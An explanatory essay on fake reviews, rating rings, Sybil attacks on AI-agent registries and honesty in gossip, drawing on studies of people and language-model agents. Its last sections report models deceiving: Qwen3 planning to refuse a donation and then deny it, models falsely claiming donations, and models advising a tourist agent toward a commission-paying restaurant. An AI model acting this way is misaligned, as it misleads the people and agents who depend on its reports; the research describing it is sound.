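On Amazon, faking a bad review of a rival's product costs a seller more than faking a good review of its own. A verified one-star review of a rival's $25 product costs the attacker about $27.40 in price, tax and PayPal fee, and the rival keeps the proceeds of the sale. Customers who avoid the rival may also buy from any of a dozen other sellers instead of the attacker. He and colleagues therefore think that fake negative reviews are unlikely to be common on Amazon.

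Attacks are much cheaper on a site where people can post without buying anything. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, used this difference to look for fake hotel reviews. Only customers could review a hotel on the travel site Expedia, while anyone could on TripAdvisor. A bad hotel should do badly on both sites, so the researchers compared each hotel's reviews on one with its reviews on the other.

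Mayzlin and colleagues argued that independent hotels whose owners had only one property had the most to gain from fake reviews, and branded chain hotels whose owners had several had the least. As they expected, hotels with a strong incentive to cheat had a larger share of five-star reviews on TripAdvisor, relative to Expedia. The neighbours of these hotels had more one- and two-star reviews on TripAdvisor, again relative to Expedia.

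This method can't show that any particular review is fake. TripAdvisor and Expedia users may also differ in how much they like independent hotels, which could explain the extra praise. But it is much harder to think of an innocent reason why a hotel would get worse reviews on one site because of who owns the hotel next door.

Luca and Zervas counted the reviews that software at Yelp, a site for reviewing local businesses, had filtered out as suspicious. According to the summary by He and colleagues, these reviews were more common for businesses with low ratings, independent restaurants and restaurants with more close competitors. The count is only a rough measure of fake reviews, because the software surely misses some and filters out some honest reviews. Even so, independent businesses stand out in both studies, which fits other research showing that reviews matter less to well-known brands.

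### Random ratings in a web experiment

A fake review can help the person who pays for it without doing much damage to the market as a whole. In *How to Disrupt a Market*, Gallo, Heath and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of false ratings on a whole market. They wanted to know how police could damage online markets for stolen data and malware, and false ratings seemed an obvious method.

In a spring 2022 experiment, Americans recruited online traded for 20 rounds in markets of three sellers and four buyers. Sellers could produce regular goods and advertise them as superior. Buyers saw each seller's average rating and last three ratings, chose whether to buy, and then rated the seller from 1 to 5. In one version, the software replaced each rating with a different, random one 20 percent of the time. In another, one purchase in five never arrived, and buyers didn't know that the seller wasn't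 to blame.

Each version had 14 markets. In the last ten rounds, participants realised 29.1 percent of the possible gains from trade when all ratings were genuine and 34.9 percent when some were random, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When deliveries failed, they realised only 8.7 percent.

The false ratings in this experiment were random, so they rarely made a bad seller look better than a good one. If a false rating is equally likely to be any of the other ratings, a seller whose buyers always give 5 ends up with an average of 4.5, and a seller who always gets 1 ends up with 1.5. The gap shrinks by a quarter, but the better seller still ranks higher. A rating ring can do more harm because it picks its targets and can reverse that order. Gallo and colleagues suggest that an attack aimed only at the best-rated sellers might do more damage.

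Buyers could also return to sellers they already knew. When buyers made a purchase while their previous seller had something on offer, they chose that seller about half the time. Gallo and colleagues think this may be why the attack failed, since a buyer who knows the seller doesn't need the ratings. Strangers who trade only once have no past experience with each other to rely on.

The experiment was also small, and its standard errors are compatible with anything from a loss of about 9 percentage points to a gain of about 20. There was one sign of harm, though it did not hold up in every statistical test. Over all 20 rounds, buyers who could have bought something declined 33 percent of the time when some ratings were random, compared with 22 percent when all were genuine.

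### Copying the network

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that a large class of formulas for combining ratings can't defeat rating rings. The computer scientist Traupman describes the class as formulas under which reputations stay the same when members swap names. Such formulas consider only who rated whom and how, and treat all identities alike. They include averages, totals and, as long as every member starts out equal, formulas that give extra weight to raters who have good ratings themselves.

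The proof works by copying the whole network. Imagine a market with 50 members in which Ana has the best score and Max has a poor one. Max opens 50 false accounts, one for each member, and has them rate one another exactly as the real members have. The site now contains two identical networks, so a rule that ignores names has to give the false Ana the same score as the real one. Max can then trade under the false Ana's account with the best score in the market. Such a rule can prevent this only by giving everyone the same score, which would make it useless.

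The theorem shows that the attack is always possible, but creating fifty accounts with invented histories could cost Max more than he gains. Sites can discourage this by charging an entry fee or, as Traupman mentions, by making each new user solve a puzzle that is hard for software. But Max seldom needs to copy the whole network. If the site shows a plain average, a new account needs only one false friend to get a perfect score.

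### Rings in a registry for AI agents

Identities and ratings cost very little to create under ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents on blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single operator controls. The standard went live on Ethereum in January 2026. Anyone can register an agent, and any account can rate it except those of its owner and authorised operators. An owner can get around this restriction by rating from another account. The registry stores the ratings and can calculate their mean for any set of reviewers, but readers must decide which reviewers to trust.

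Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 and looked for rings by tracing who had funded the reviewers' accounts. A new account needs some of the blockchain's currency before it can post a rating, and the ledger records who sent it. If several reviewers' funding traced back to the same original account, Xiong and colleagues flagged them all as a possible coordinated campaign.

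| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Researchers have measured suspected rings in these registries and found very high numbers. However, a shared funder doesn't prove that accounts belong to a ring. The method would also flag two strangers who got their first currency from the same service.

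Other evidence makes an innocent explanation less likely. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through the same contract. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction. On each of the three blockchains, at least 98.7 percent of ratings had no record of a payment or a task. Only 6.2 percent of reviewers on Base had ever sent a payment the way customers there commonly pay agents. Even if the method flags too many accounts, very few of these ratings can be tied to a real customer.

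Among agents that had both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain. The largest group on BNB Smart Chain, with 20 accounts, posted 21,863 ratings, most of them 70. This activity looks more like automated mass rating than a campaign to make particular agents look excellent.

Honest ratings give an agent little protection against such groups. Suppose an agent has ten ratings that average 80, and scores can't exceed 100. If a group adds ten ratings of 100, the average rises to 90. Most agents have far fewer ratings, and Xiong and colleagues found that a single top rating would lift the median agent to 90. On Base this costs about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent with traceable income had received $0.70, about 259 times as much. The registry doesn't limit scores to 100, which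 makes attacks even easier. Its most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

These findings concern whoever controls the accounts, probably people running simple scripts, and don't show that AI agents decide to form rings. Many of the rated agents may not work, since only 3 to 15 percent of registered agents, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file that listed a service. Xiong and colleagues didn't establish whether the false ratings cost any customer money. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) combines ratings and registration files, which should help others test different ways of finding rings.

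Outsiders can't trace the money like this in marketplaces that keep their records private, but researchers can simulate a marketplace. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), buyers run by language models purchase goods whose quality they can't see, and one dishonest party controls several sellers. Each seller has its own reputation, based on the last ten votes it received, and buyers can't tell which sellers are controlled by the same party. Complaints about one seller therefore don't affect the others' reputations. The simulation models how such a fraud could work but doesn't measure how common it is in real marketplaces.

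### Trust measured from known members

Max's copy of the market succeeds because the rule gives no basis for ranking the original above it. A site can provide one by choosing some members it knows to be honest and measuring everyone else's trust outward from them. However much the false accounts praise one another, their scores stay low unless someone connected to the known members also trusts them. Such a rule doesn't treat all identities alike, so the impossibility result doesn't apply to it. According to Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, Cheng and Friedman showed that some rules that treat identities unequally resist Sybils.

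Some of these rules treat trust like water in pipes. Each member decides how much to trust each other member, and that amount sets the capacity of the pipe between them. A buyer can trust a seller only as much as can flow through the pipes between them, including those that run through other members. If two pipes with a capacity of 10 each lead from honest members to a ring, no more than 20 can flow in from outside, even if the ring adds thousands of accounts and connects them with pipes that have a capacity of 1,000 each.

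*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) uses this idea to limit payments between AI agents in open markets such as those built on ERC-8004. A payment goes through only if enough trust is free along a path from buyer to seller, and it reserves that trust until the buyer gives feedback. Good or neutral feedback frees the trust for other payments, and bad feedback uses it up permanently. In the example, honest buyers have at most 20 at risk with the ring at any one time, however many accounts it opens. Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on a network built from Ethereum transactions, with up to 10,000 Sybils, and losses stayed within the limit. They designed the attacks themselves, so real attackers may find others.

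This protection requires somebody to choose the first trusted members, which gives that person a good deal of power in a market that was supposed to be open to all. If one of the chosen members is careless or dishonest, the ring gains as much trust as that member extends to it. New sellers have no connections, so AgentValve charges them a fee for a first link to a trusted member. Honest sellers can also lose business, because a seller whose connections can carry only $20 can't accept a $50 order, even if it would have delivered perfectly.

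A malicious buyer can still pay an honest seller, receive good service and leave a false complaint, which destroys trust between honest members. AgentValve limits this damage by making attackers first earn the trust they need for such payments, which they can do only by buying from honest sellers and giving good feedback. It also limits the number of links each payment can pass through. If the limit is H links, every dollar that attackers pay to honest sellers can destroy at most H − 1 dollars of trust among honest members. With a limit of four, attackers who spend $100 can destroy up to $300 of trust.

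## When is gossip about others dishonest?

The operator of a trading site decides who may rate whom, on what scale, and who sees the result. People who gossip choose for themselves whom to talk about, whom to tell, and what to say, if anything.

People who gossip can choose who hears them, which removes much of the fear of retaliation that kept eBay's buyers quiet. For *Gossip and reputation in everyday life* (2021), 309 people in the Netherlands reported 5,284 instances of gossip they passed on or heard over ten days. They tended to share gossip in ways that gave its subject little chance to retaliate. This makes honest criticism easier, but also false criticism, because people can't answer accusations they never hear. Listeners overwhelmingly believed what they heard and changed their opinion of the subject.

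When reporters can word gossip freely, a liar can say "someone told me" instead of claiming to have seen anything, and a listener who later learns the truth can hardly call that a lie. *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game* describes an earlier study in several languages, in which people presented information as hearsay more often when it was false. They did so even more when the characters in the story were competing for something scarce.

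A reporter who wants to protect a friend may be able to stay silent instead of lying. On a site that counts sales, a missing rating is at least a weak sign of dissatisfaction, but silence in gossip is harder to notice because nobody can count the conversations in which a person's name didn't come up.

### The reporter's stakes

*Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* (Wu, Számadó and colleagues, 2021) explains why reporters lie or tell the truth in gossip by what they gain from the consequences. A reporter's stake in someone is the amount the reporter gains when that person gains 1. It might be 0.5 for a brother, 0 for a stranger and −0.5 for a rival. Biologists call this stake fitness interdependence, and the paper uses payoffs in simple games to represent fitness.

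Gossip affects what the listener does, which changes the payoffs of both the listener and the subject. Let s_L and s_S be the reporter's stakes in the listener and the subject. Let ΔL and ΔS be how much better off each of them is if the reporter tells the truth instead of lying. Honesty pays when

s_L ΔL + s_S ΔS > 0.

Suppose Lee asks Mara whether her brother Dan is reliable. Mara has a stake of 0.1 in Lee's payoff and 0.5 in Dan's. As in the donation game, Lee is deciding whether to do Dan a favour that would lower Lee's payoff by 1 and raise Dan's by 3, and Lee helps only people with a good reputation. If Dan is unreliable and Mara says so, Lee ends up 1 better off and Dan 3 worse off than if she lies. For Mara, the effect of telling the truth is 0.1 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1.4, so she gains by lying.

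Now suppose Lee is deciding whether to run a market stall with Dan. Together they would earn 4 each. Either could earn 2 by working alone, but anyone who turns up at the stall and finds no partner earns nothing. If Dan is unreliable, he won't turn up and will earn 2 on his own whatever Lee does. Telling Lee the truth therefore leaves Dan's earnings unchanged and raises Lee's from 0 to 2. Mara gains 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 by telling the truth, even though Dan is her brother.

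The table gives Mara's gain from honesty in each situation, and what that gain would be if she were Dan's rival, with a stake of −0.5 in him. A negative number means she gains by lying.

| Lee's decision | Dan's true character | Mara is Dan's sister | Mara is Dan's rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour | Reliable | +1.4 | −1.6 |
| Favour | Unreliable | −1.4 | +1.6 |
| Market stall | Reliable | +2.2 | −1.8 |
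| Market stall | Unreliable | +0.2 | +0.2 |

As a rival, Mara calls Dan unreliable in all four situations. Sometimes this is true, but Lee learns nothing from it, because Mara would have said the same if it were false. As a sister, she praises Dan whenever a favour is at issue, which is just as useless to Lee. Only her advice about the stall depends on what Dan is really like.

In the donation game, no combination of stakes makes a reporter honest about both reliable and unreliable subjects, because the conditions that Wu and colleagues derive for the two cases are exact opposites. Lee loses 1 and Dan gains 3 from the favour whatever Dan did in the past, so Mara wants Lee to make the same decision either way. A kind person who cared equally about Lee and Dan would praise everybody, because the recipient of each favour gains more than the giver loses. Honest gossip therefore needs some other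 support, such as a norm against lying or a concern about how Dan will behave once he finds that he can get away with being unreliable.

Reporters can often tell whether honesty or lying serves their interests without exact numbers. If the truth helps people they want to help and hurts people they want to hurt, honesty serves them better, and if it does the reverse, lying does. They need to compare the sizes of the two effects only when the effects conflict. Wu and colleagues added random errors to the reporter's estimates and found that these led to wrong choices mostly in such cases, where the two effects nearly cancel.

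Wu and colleagues assume that listeners believe everything, which is probably their boldest simplification. If Lee knew that Mara and Dan were rivals, he might ignore her, and then her lie would gain her nothing. In their model, reporters also know the truth about the subject, always say something and face no penalty for lying.

*Nasty and Noble Notes* (Dores Cruz, van der Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a laboratory experiment with 126 reporters and 3,024 opportunities to gossip, which varied how the reporter's earnings depended on the players' earnings. The reporter watched one player (the subject) choose whether to cooperate and could then gossip about that choice to a second player (the listener), who chose next. If both players cooperated, each earned €3. If only one cooperated, the defector earned €6 and the cooperator earned nothing. If both defected, neither earned anything. The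 reporter received the same amount as the subject, the same amount as the listener, or an amount that depended on neither.

Reporters who shared the subject's earnings lied more often than independent reporters, mainly by describing defectors as cooperators. Reporters who shared the listener's earnings did not lie more often, although they could have gained by describing a cooperator as a defector.

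The size of the gain may partly explain this. If the listener responds in kind, covering for a defector raises the subject's earnings from nothing to €6, while slandering a cooperator raises the listener's only from €3 to €6. Listeners who want to exploit a cooperator also don't need to be lied to. Or perhaps people are more reluctant to slander someone who behaved well than to cover for someone who didn't.

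### Lies that earn the reporter nothing

A reporter with no stake in either person gains nothing by telling the truth or by lying. *Will Any Gossip Do?* (Fonseca and Peters, 2017) examines what people do in that position, using an experiment with 288 people at the University of Exeter.

The experiment was a trust game with 15 rounds. In each round, an investor received 10 units of money and could send any part of it to an agent. The amount was multiplied by three or six, depending on the agent's type, and the agent could return any amount. The investor then wrote to the agent's next investor, stating how much they had sent, how much the agent had returned and which type the agent was. The true figures stayed on the screen, so nobody had to rely on memory. Investors couldn't identify one another or follow an agent from round to round.

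Groups of 12 played under one of four conditions, with six groups in each:

- no messages at all
- gossip, as just described
- true records supplied by the computer, while investors wrote only to the experimenters
- gossip with a 50 percent chance in each round that an investor received a message meant for someone else

Where investors wrote messages, about 20 percent of the messages contained something false, and 53 percent of investors sent at least one false message. Carelessness explains only some of this, since investors misstated 11 to 12 percent of individual items when they wrote to one another, compared with 4 percent when they wrote to the experimenters.

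Among investors who admitted lying, 53 percent said they had made bad agents look worse to punish them, and 26 percent said they had exaggerated the virtues of good agents to reward them. Consistent with this, 31 percent of messages about agents who had returned no more than a tenth of the money made the agent look worse than the facts did, compared with 10 to 15 percent of messages about agents who had returned more. The investors had no stake in the agents when the game began, but an investor may well want an agent who has just cheated them to suffer. Wu and colleagues treat such anger as a sign of a negative stake.

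The lies did little damage. By the last five rounds, investors sent more money when they could gossip than when they had no messages, and about as much as when they saw true records. With either gossip or true records, agents returned about twice the share they returned without messages. Investors relied about two and a half times as much on true records as on gossip, but agents didn't take advantage of this. With only six groups in each condition, Fonseca and Peters could have missed a modest difference.

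Misdirected messages did much more harm. After the first five rounds, investors who might be reading about the wrong agent sent less than those with ordinary gossip, and the amount they sent no longer clearly differed from that of investors who received no messages. Their agents still returned more than agents nobody could gossip about. Half of these messages could be about someone else, whereas an exaggerated complaint about a cheat still warns the next investor about the right person.

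### Lies told to rivals

In a later study, *Truth, Lies, and Gossip*, Peters and Fonseca (2020) gave some investors a reason to mislead one another. The 320 participants played 20 rounds of a similar game in groups of 16, and every player was red or blue. In half of the groups, the red investors competed with the blue ones, and each investor on the side that earned more received a bonus of five Australian dollars. In the other groups, colour did not affect anyone's pay.

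Without competition, about one message in five was a lie, much as before. Competing investors lied in 20 percent of their messages to their own side and 43 percent to the other side. They had a negative stake in listeners on the other side, so Wu and colleagues would predict this increase.

Peters and Fonseca also distinguished two kinds of lie: exaggerations, which make a good agent look better or a bad agent look worse, and misrepresentations, which make a good agent look worse or a bad agent look better. Competition led investors to send more misrepresentations to the other side, and the investors who explained these lies said they wanted to harm the listener. Exaggerations often had a friendlier purpose. One investor said that after sending 5 tokens and getting 3 back, they would tell teammates they had sent 10 and got nothing back, so that nobody would trust that agent.

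By the definition used here, an exaggeration is still a misreport, but it can support cooperation. In the groups without competition, the link between an agent's conduct in one round and the amount the next investor sent was stronger after an exaggerated message than after a true one. Misrepresentation removed this link or slightly reversed it. Trustworthy agents earned less after a misrepresentation, and untrustworthy ones earned more. A count of false messages is therefore a poor measure of the damage unless it separates exaggerations from misrepresentations.

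Some of the lies were complete inventions. In about a quarter of the rounds, the investor sent nothing, often because the last message had described the agent as untrustworthy, and so learned nothing new about the agent. Yet 166 messages from such rounds claimed that the agent had kept an entire investment, averaging about 8 tokens. Such messages can reinforce a suspicion because they look like new evidence to the next reader. By the researchers' counts, roughly 38 percent of messages were false when the investor had sent nothing, compared with 22 percent when the investor had sent something.

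Listeners allowed for rivalry fairly well. In groups without competition, investors sent 5.17 more tokens when told that an agent had returned half the money rather than none. In competing groups, the difference was 3.39 tokens when the message came from the investor's own side and 1.71 when it came from the other side. But competition didn't measurably reduce overall trust or the share that agents returned, which was 34 percent with competition and 37 percent without.

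This last result is less reassuring than it looks. Peters and Fonseca didn't tell the agents that investors were competing, and the agents never saw the messages, so they had no reason to suspect that a good reputation had become less valuable. In a market where sellers can see that buyers ignore half of what they hear, some sellers would probably start to cheat.

Listeners don't always correct for dishonesty properly either. In another experiment, in *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation*, participants kept private scores of one another and changed them in line with the gossip they received. Under strong competition, bad reports lowered the score of the person they described by more than usual, and good reports raised it by less. If rivals lie mostly by speaking badly of one another, giving bad reports extra weight is the wrong correction.

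### Several comments about one person

So far each listener had only one report. In *Multiple gossip statements and their effect on reputation and trustworthiness*, Sommerfeld, Krambeck and Milinski (2008) tested whether several reports protect listeners better. Their 132 biology students in Kiel and Vienna played in groups of 12. In most rounds, each student could pay €1.25 so that another received €2. After six such rounds, the students saw one another's records and wrote comments of up to 50 characters about them. Later they decided whether to give to someone after seeing that person's record, one comment about them or three comments by different writers.

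Students who had read three comments distinguished more sharply between generous and mean recipients than those who had read one. On the fitted lines, recipients who had given once in six rounds received help 16 percent of the time from students who had read three comments and 26 percent from those who had read one. For recipients who had given every time, the figures were 84 and 75 percent. Each line is fitted to only six points, so these numbers are rough.

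Sommerfeld and colleagues also showed the students prepared sets of comments in which one contradicted the rest. The students generally followed the majority. They gave significantly more often after two good comments and one bad than after two bad and one good, so one false comment among three would rarely have determined whether they gave.

Following the majority of comments protects a listener only if the lies are independent. Suppose each of three comments is false with probability 0.2. The majority is then false about 10 percent of the time, half the risk of relying on a single comment. If all three writers heard the story from the same person, the risk stays at 20 percent. If each comment is false with probability 0.4, as among rivals, the majority misleads the listener 35 percent of the time. The students who wrote the comments had no stake in the people they described, so few had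 a reason to lie or to agree on a lie.

*Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* cites work by Hess and Hagen in which people gave more credit to gossip from several independent sources and considered the reporter's relationship with the subject. In conversation, though, listeners often can't tell whether three people each saw something or all heard it from one person.

### Which rumours should people pass on?

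Laboratory groups last an hour or two, too short to show whether liars would eventually take over. *Evolution of rumours that discriminate lying defectors* (Nakamaru and Kawata, 2004) simulates this with a population in which random pairs play a prisoner's dilemma once. Each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each player follows one of 39 strategies, which combine rules for playing, starting rumours and passing them on, and successful strategies spread through the population.

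The liars in the model defect and tell others that they are cooperative. Nakamaru and Kawata first tested them against "advisors", who cooperate and start rumours about defectors. The advisors usually kept the liars out, even though the same two players seldom met twice, because the liars' next partners heard the warnings in time. When true rumours seldom reached the advisors and false ones spread quickly, the advisors cooperated with liars who had a good reputation, and the liars multiplied.

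"Conditional advisors" pass on a rumour only if it comes from someone who has cooperated with them. They resisted the liars even under those conditions. If a liar cheats Ann and then tells her he is a good partner, she won't repeat it. Only people he has cooperated with will pass on his story, and cooperating is what he hoped to avoid. Honest advisors cooperate anyway, so their warnings continue to circulate.

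Cooperators who judged others only by their own past dealings with them lost to the liars under the same conditions, because with so many partners, most defectors a player meets are new to that player. A cooperator needs other players' warnings to avoid losing to a defector at their first meeting, and uses past dealings to decide whose warnings to repeat.

The rule works because, in this model, the people who lie are also the people who defect. A player who cooperates with everyone but spreads false stories about a rival would pass the test. In the simulations by Számadó and colleagues, where cooperation nearly always collapsed, honesty and cooperation evolved as separate traits, so good treatment would have been a much poorer guide to honesty. Peters and Fonseca's investors lied twice as often to rivals as to teammates, so someone who is honest with one listener may well deceive another.

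Accuracy also mattered in a more recent model. According to Stanford News (2024), a team including the psychologist Michele Gelfand simulated agents with six strategies for exchanging gossip. The prospect of gossip deterred selfish behaviour, but cooperation thrived only when the gossip was accurate.

### Forum talk in two illegal markets

Macanovic, Przepiorka and Buskens (2026), in *Governing the Agora*, tested whether buyers still have much use for gossip when they can see sellers' scores. They studied two large online markets for illegal goods, where a cheated buyer can hardly go to the police, and combined records of transactions and sellers' scores with the text of discussions in the markets' forums.

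Traders and administrators relied on the forums as well as the scores. When a reputable seller was suspected of fraud, discussions between traders and administrators resolved the matter faster than the reputation system did.

Forum discussion can expose a dishonest seller sooner than an average rating can. Suppose a seller with 2,000 good ratings stops shipping and keeps the money. After 50 complaints, the seller's score is still 97.6 percent positive. Buyers may also wait weeks for a parcel before they leave a bad rating. On a forum, five people can discover in an afternoon that none of their orders has arrived, and an administrator who reads the thread can act on it. A comment can also explain that the trouble began last Tuesday, which an average over several years hides.

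A rival could use the same forum to destroy an honest seller. As a competitor, the rival has a negative stake in the seller and little or no stake in the readers, so by Wu and colleagues' reasoning the rival will accuse the seller whether or not the parcels arrive. Unless the forum admits only people with a proven purchase, posting the accusation takes just a few minutes, whereas a verified review on Amazon requires buying something first.

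Macanovic and colleagues compare speed, but a fast verdict helps buyers only if it is usually right. Public discussion has some advantages over private rumour for accuracy, because the accused seller can read and answer the charge, and other customers can say whether their own orders arrived. But a rival with several accounts can use them to support its own accusation, and a seller can do the same in defence.

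A false accusation is also less likely to pay when the accuser has more to lose. Suppose a rival's false accusation has a 10 percent chance of succeeding, and success would bring the rival $500 in extra profit. The expected gain is $50. If the rival posts from an established account worth $2,000 in future business and has a 5 percent chance of losing it, the expected loss is $100 and the accusation doesn't pay. A rival who posts from an account opened that morning risks almost nothing. Readers therefore have good reason to give less weight to accusations from new accounts, though this also makes it harder for a new customer who really was cheated to be believed.

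## Do language-model agents report honestly on one another?

Most of the reporters discussed so far have been people. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, such as GPT or Claude, decides what to do next, for example whether to answer a message, buy a product or run code. Groups of these agents now share work and read one another's messages, so each has to decide which of the others to believe.

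The findings about people may not apply to language models. A model has no family to protect and no old rivals, but its instructions can give it similar motives, and it learned to write from people who had them. Researchers have begun to test such agents directly, and the results differ so much between models that a single figure for "AI agents" would mean very little.

### Gossip among eight models

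Zhu and colleagues ran their donation game five times with each of eight language models from 2024 and 2025. Each group had nine agents running on the same model. A donation cost the donor 1 and gave the recipient 5. In the instructions, the researchers described the agents as self-interested, told them to maximise their own long-run payoff with a discount factor of 0.99, and said that the game would never end. They stopped it after 36 rounds, when every agent had met each of the other eight once, as donor in four of those meetings and as recipient in the other four.

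In one version, only the pair knew what the donor had done. In the other, the recipient then posted a message about the donor to the whole group. It chose one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and then wrote up to 150 words. The messages stayed in a public log and, according to the agents' instructions, might affect how others treated the donor later.

Without gossip, six of the eight models never donated, GPT-4o Mini donated 36 percent of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite donated 8 percent of the time. With gossip, every model donated at least 60 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode always did. The lower figures are rough. Qwen3, for example, averaged 69 percent with a standard error of 24 points, because its five runs varied widely.

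Gossip had more mixed effects in other games. In a version with groups of five where both partners chose at once, DeepSeek's reasoning mode again went from never cooperating to always cooperating, but Gemini reached only 23 percent cooperation and Llama 4 Maverick 17 percent. Zhu and colleagues also built a small market in which buyers could review sellers. Reviews raised the share of high-quality goods from 11 to 99 percent when DeepSeek's reasoning mode ran the agents, and from 0 to 13 percent when GPT-4o Mini did.

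The agents needed to agree on what a report meant. When recipients could send only a 1 or a 0 and the instructions didn't explain the digits, o4-mini's donation rate fell from 98 to 20 percent. Once the instructions said that 1 meant approval, it rose to 99 percent. Zhu and colleagues argue that written gossip still works better than digits, because four models donated less often with digits even with the explanation. But with five runs per model, each of these differences could be due to chance.

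### Praise, criticism and false messages

Most models praised agents that donated, but they differed more in how they described agents that refused. Models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models, which are built to work through a problem before answering, mostly criticised the agents that refused. Chat models, which are built to answer directly, mostly wrote neutral comments about them.

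A neutral comment can be honest. The next donor learns as much about Max from "Max kept his unit" as from an angry paragraph. The difference in tone between reasoning and chat models also nearly disappeared in the game where both partners chose at the same time. In that game, reasoning models used a negative tone about defectors 42.6 percent of the time and chat models 38.2 percent.

Some messages were false. In one, Gemini thanked an agent for cooperating when that agent had just refused to donate. In another, Qwen3 had received a donation but announced that the donor had defected, and advised everyone to withhold help from the donor. Neither reporter had anything to gain, and Qwen3 even called accurate feedback essential in the same message. These look more like mistakes than lies, although the false report would harm the donor either way.

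The true messages are weak evidence of honesty, because recipients had nothing to gain by lying. In the experiments with people, lying became much more common when investors competed or when a reporter shared the subject's earnings. Zhu and colleagues didn't put the recipients in either position.

### Two scripted colluders

Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of deliberate lying by adding a rating ring of two scripted agents that never donated, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the colluders.

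According to Zhu and colleagues, capable agents checked the public messages against their own experience. An agent in the donation game has no past dealings with its current partner, but it can recognise a false account of its own donation and then has reason to distrust that reporter's other messages.

The ordinary agents also have an advantage when few agents collude. Suppose two of the nine agents collude. Each colluder is the donor four times, and at most one of its four recipients is the other colluder. At least three of the four reports on it therefore come from agents it refused to help. If five of the nine colluded, all four reports on a colluder could be false praise.

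A small ring can do more harm by falsely blaming other agents. If an honest agent is paired with both colluders as recipients, half of the reports on it would be false.

This ring was also easy to catch, because its members never donated to anyone. A more careful ring would donate most of the time to build a believable record, and would smear only a few agents. Comparing ordinary agents' payoffs with the colluders' also doesn't show how much the smears reduced the ordinary agents' payoffs. For example, if the ordinary agents' average payoff fell from 2 to 1 after the ring arrived and the colluders earned 0.5, the ordinary agents would still earn more than the colluders, but only half of what they earned before.

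### Lies about one's own conduct

Donors have a reason to lie about themselves. In a further test, Zhu and colleagues let donors post their own accounts of their actions alongside the recipients' messages, so a donor could refuse to help and then claim to have helped.

The table shows how often each model donated with and without these self-reports, and how often the self-reports were true. The last column gives the share of refusals that agents admitted, calculated from the published averages. If agents that donated always said so, this share is (h − c) / (1 − c), where h is the share of true self-reports and c is the share of rounds with a donation.

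| Model | Donated, gossip only | Donated, with self-reports | True self-reports | Refusals admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | no refusals |
| o4-mini | 98% | 94% | 97% | about 50% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 99% | 92% | 91% | about 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 94% | 73% | 88% | about 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 71% | 90% | about 66% |
| Kimi-K2 | 73% | 22% | 49% | about 35% |
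| Llama 4 Maverick | 94% | 15% | 15% | about 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69% | 0% | 36% | 36% |

A model can have a high share of true reports because it seldom had a refusal to admit. GPT-4o Mini and Gemini each reported truthfully about 90 percent of the time, but GPT-4o Mini seems to have denied nearly all of its few refusals, while Gemini admitted most of its own. DeepSeek's reasoning mode always told the truth but never refused, so the test doesn't show whether it would admit a refusal.

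Zhu and colleagues conclude that gossip still promotes cooperation for most models when donors can lie about themselves, which is true compared with having no gossip. But letting donors post self-reports seems to have greatly reduced cooperation for at least three models. Llama's donation rate fell from 94 to 15 percent, Kimi's from 73 to 22 percent, and Qwen3's from 69 percent to zero.

Some of the false self-reports were clearly deliberate. In one first-round example, Qwen3 reasoned that the recipient would truthfully report its refusal, but that later donors might not know which of the two conflicting messages to believe. It concluded that it should refuse and then deny having refused.

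Refusing and then denying it was probably a poor choice for Qwen3, unless the other donors were going to refuse anyway. By the formula in the first section, with a benefit of 5, a cost of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, donating is the better choice as long as fewer than about 80 percent of refusals pass for donations, so Qwen3's denial would have had to fool about that share of its readers.

The payoffs were only numbers in the instructions, and no agent lost money or work by lying. The instructions also explained how to look for an equilibrium, so a model could cooperate by applying textbook game theory without having any settled tendency to cooperate. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned human ideas about reputation and punishment in training. The experiments show that gossip among these models can support cooperation, but they are weak evidence of how the same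 models would behave when handling someone's money.

### An adviser on commission

In *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions*, Pham (2025) gave the reporting model a reason to mislead. One model played Maya, a restaurant consultant, and a model from another developer played Alex, a tourist who wanted authentic food. Maya knew that one restaurant, Luau, was authentic and another, Coco, was commercialised. She would earn a 20 percent commission if Alex went to Coco, so honest advice would cost her $20 on a $100 meal.

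Pham varied how far Alex trusted Maya and whether the two could see their past consultations. When Alex trusted Maya fully and both could see the history, Claude 3.7 Sonnet misdirected Alex in 85 percent of trials, and three of the four models did so in most trials. When Alex only half trusted Maya, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 misdirected Alex in at most half of their trials. Nobody had told the models to deceive. According to Pham's summary, attempts to mislead Alex succeeded 95 to 100 percent of the time.

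The models may have misled Alex less often at the lower trust level because the advice was less likely to work. But a consultant who cared only about the commission would still have tried to mislead Alex, because a 50 percent chance of $20 is worth $10 on average. Perhaps some models gave weight to keeping what trust was left.

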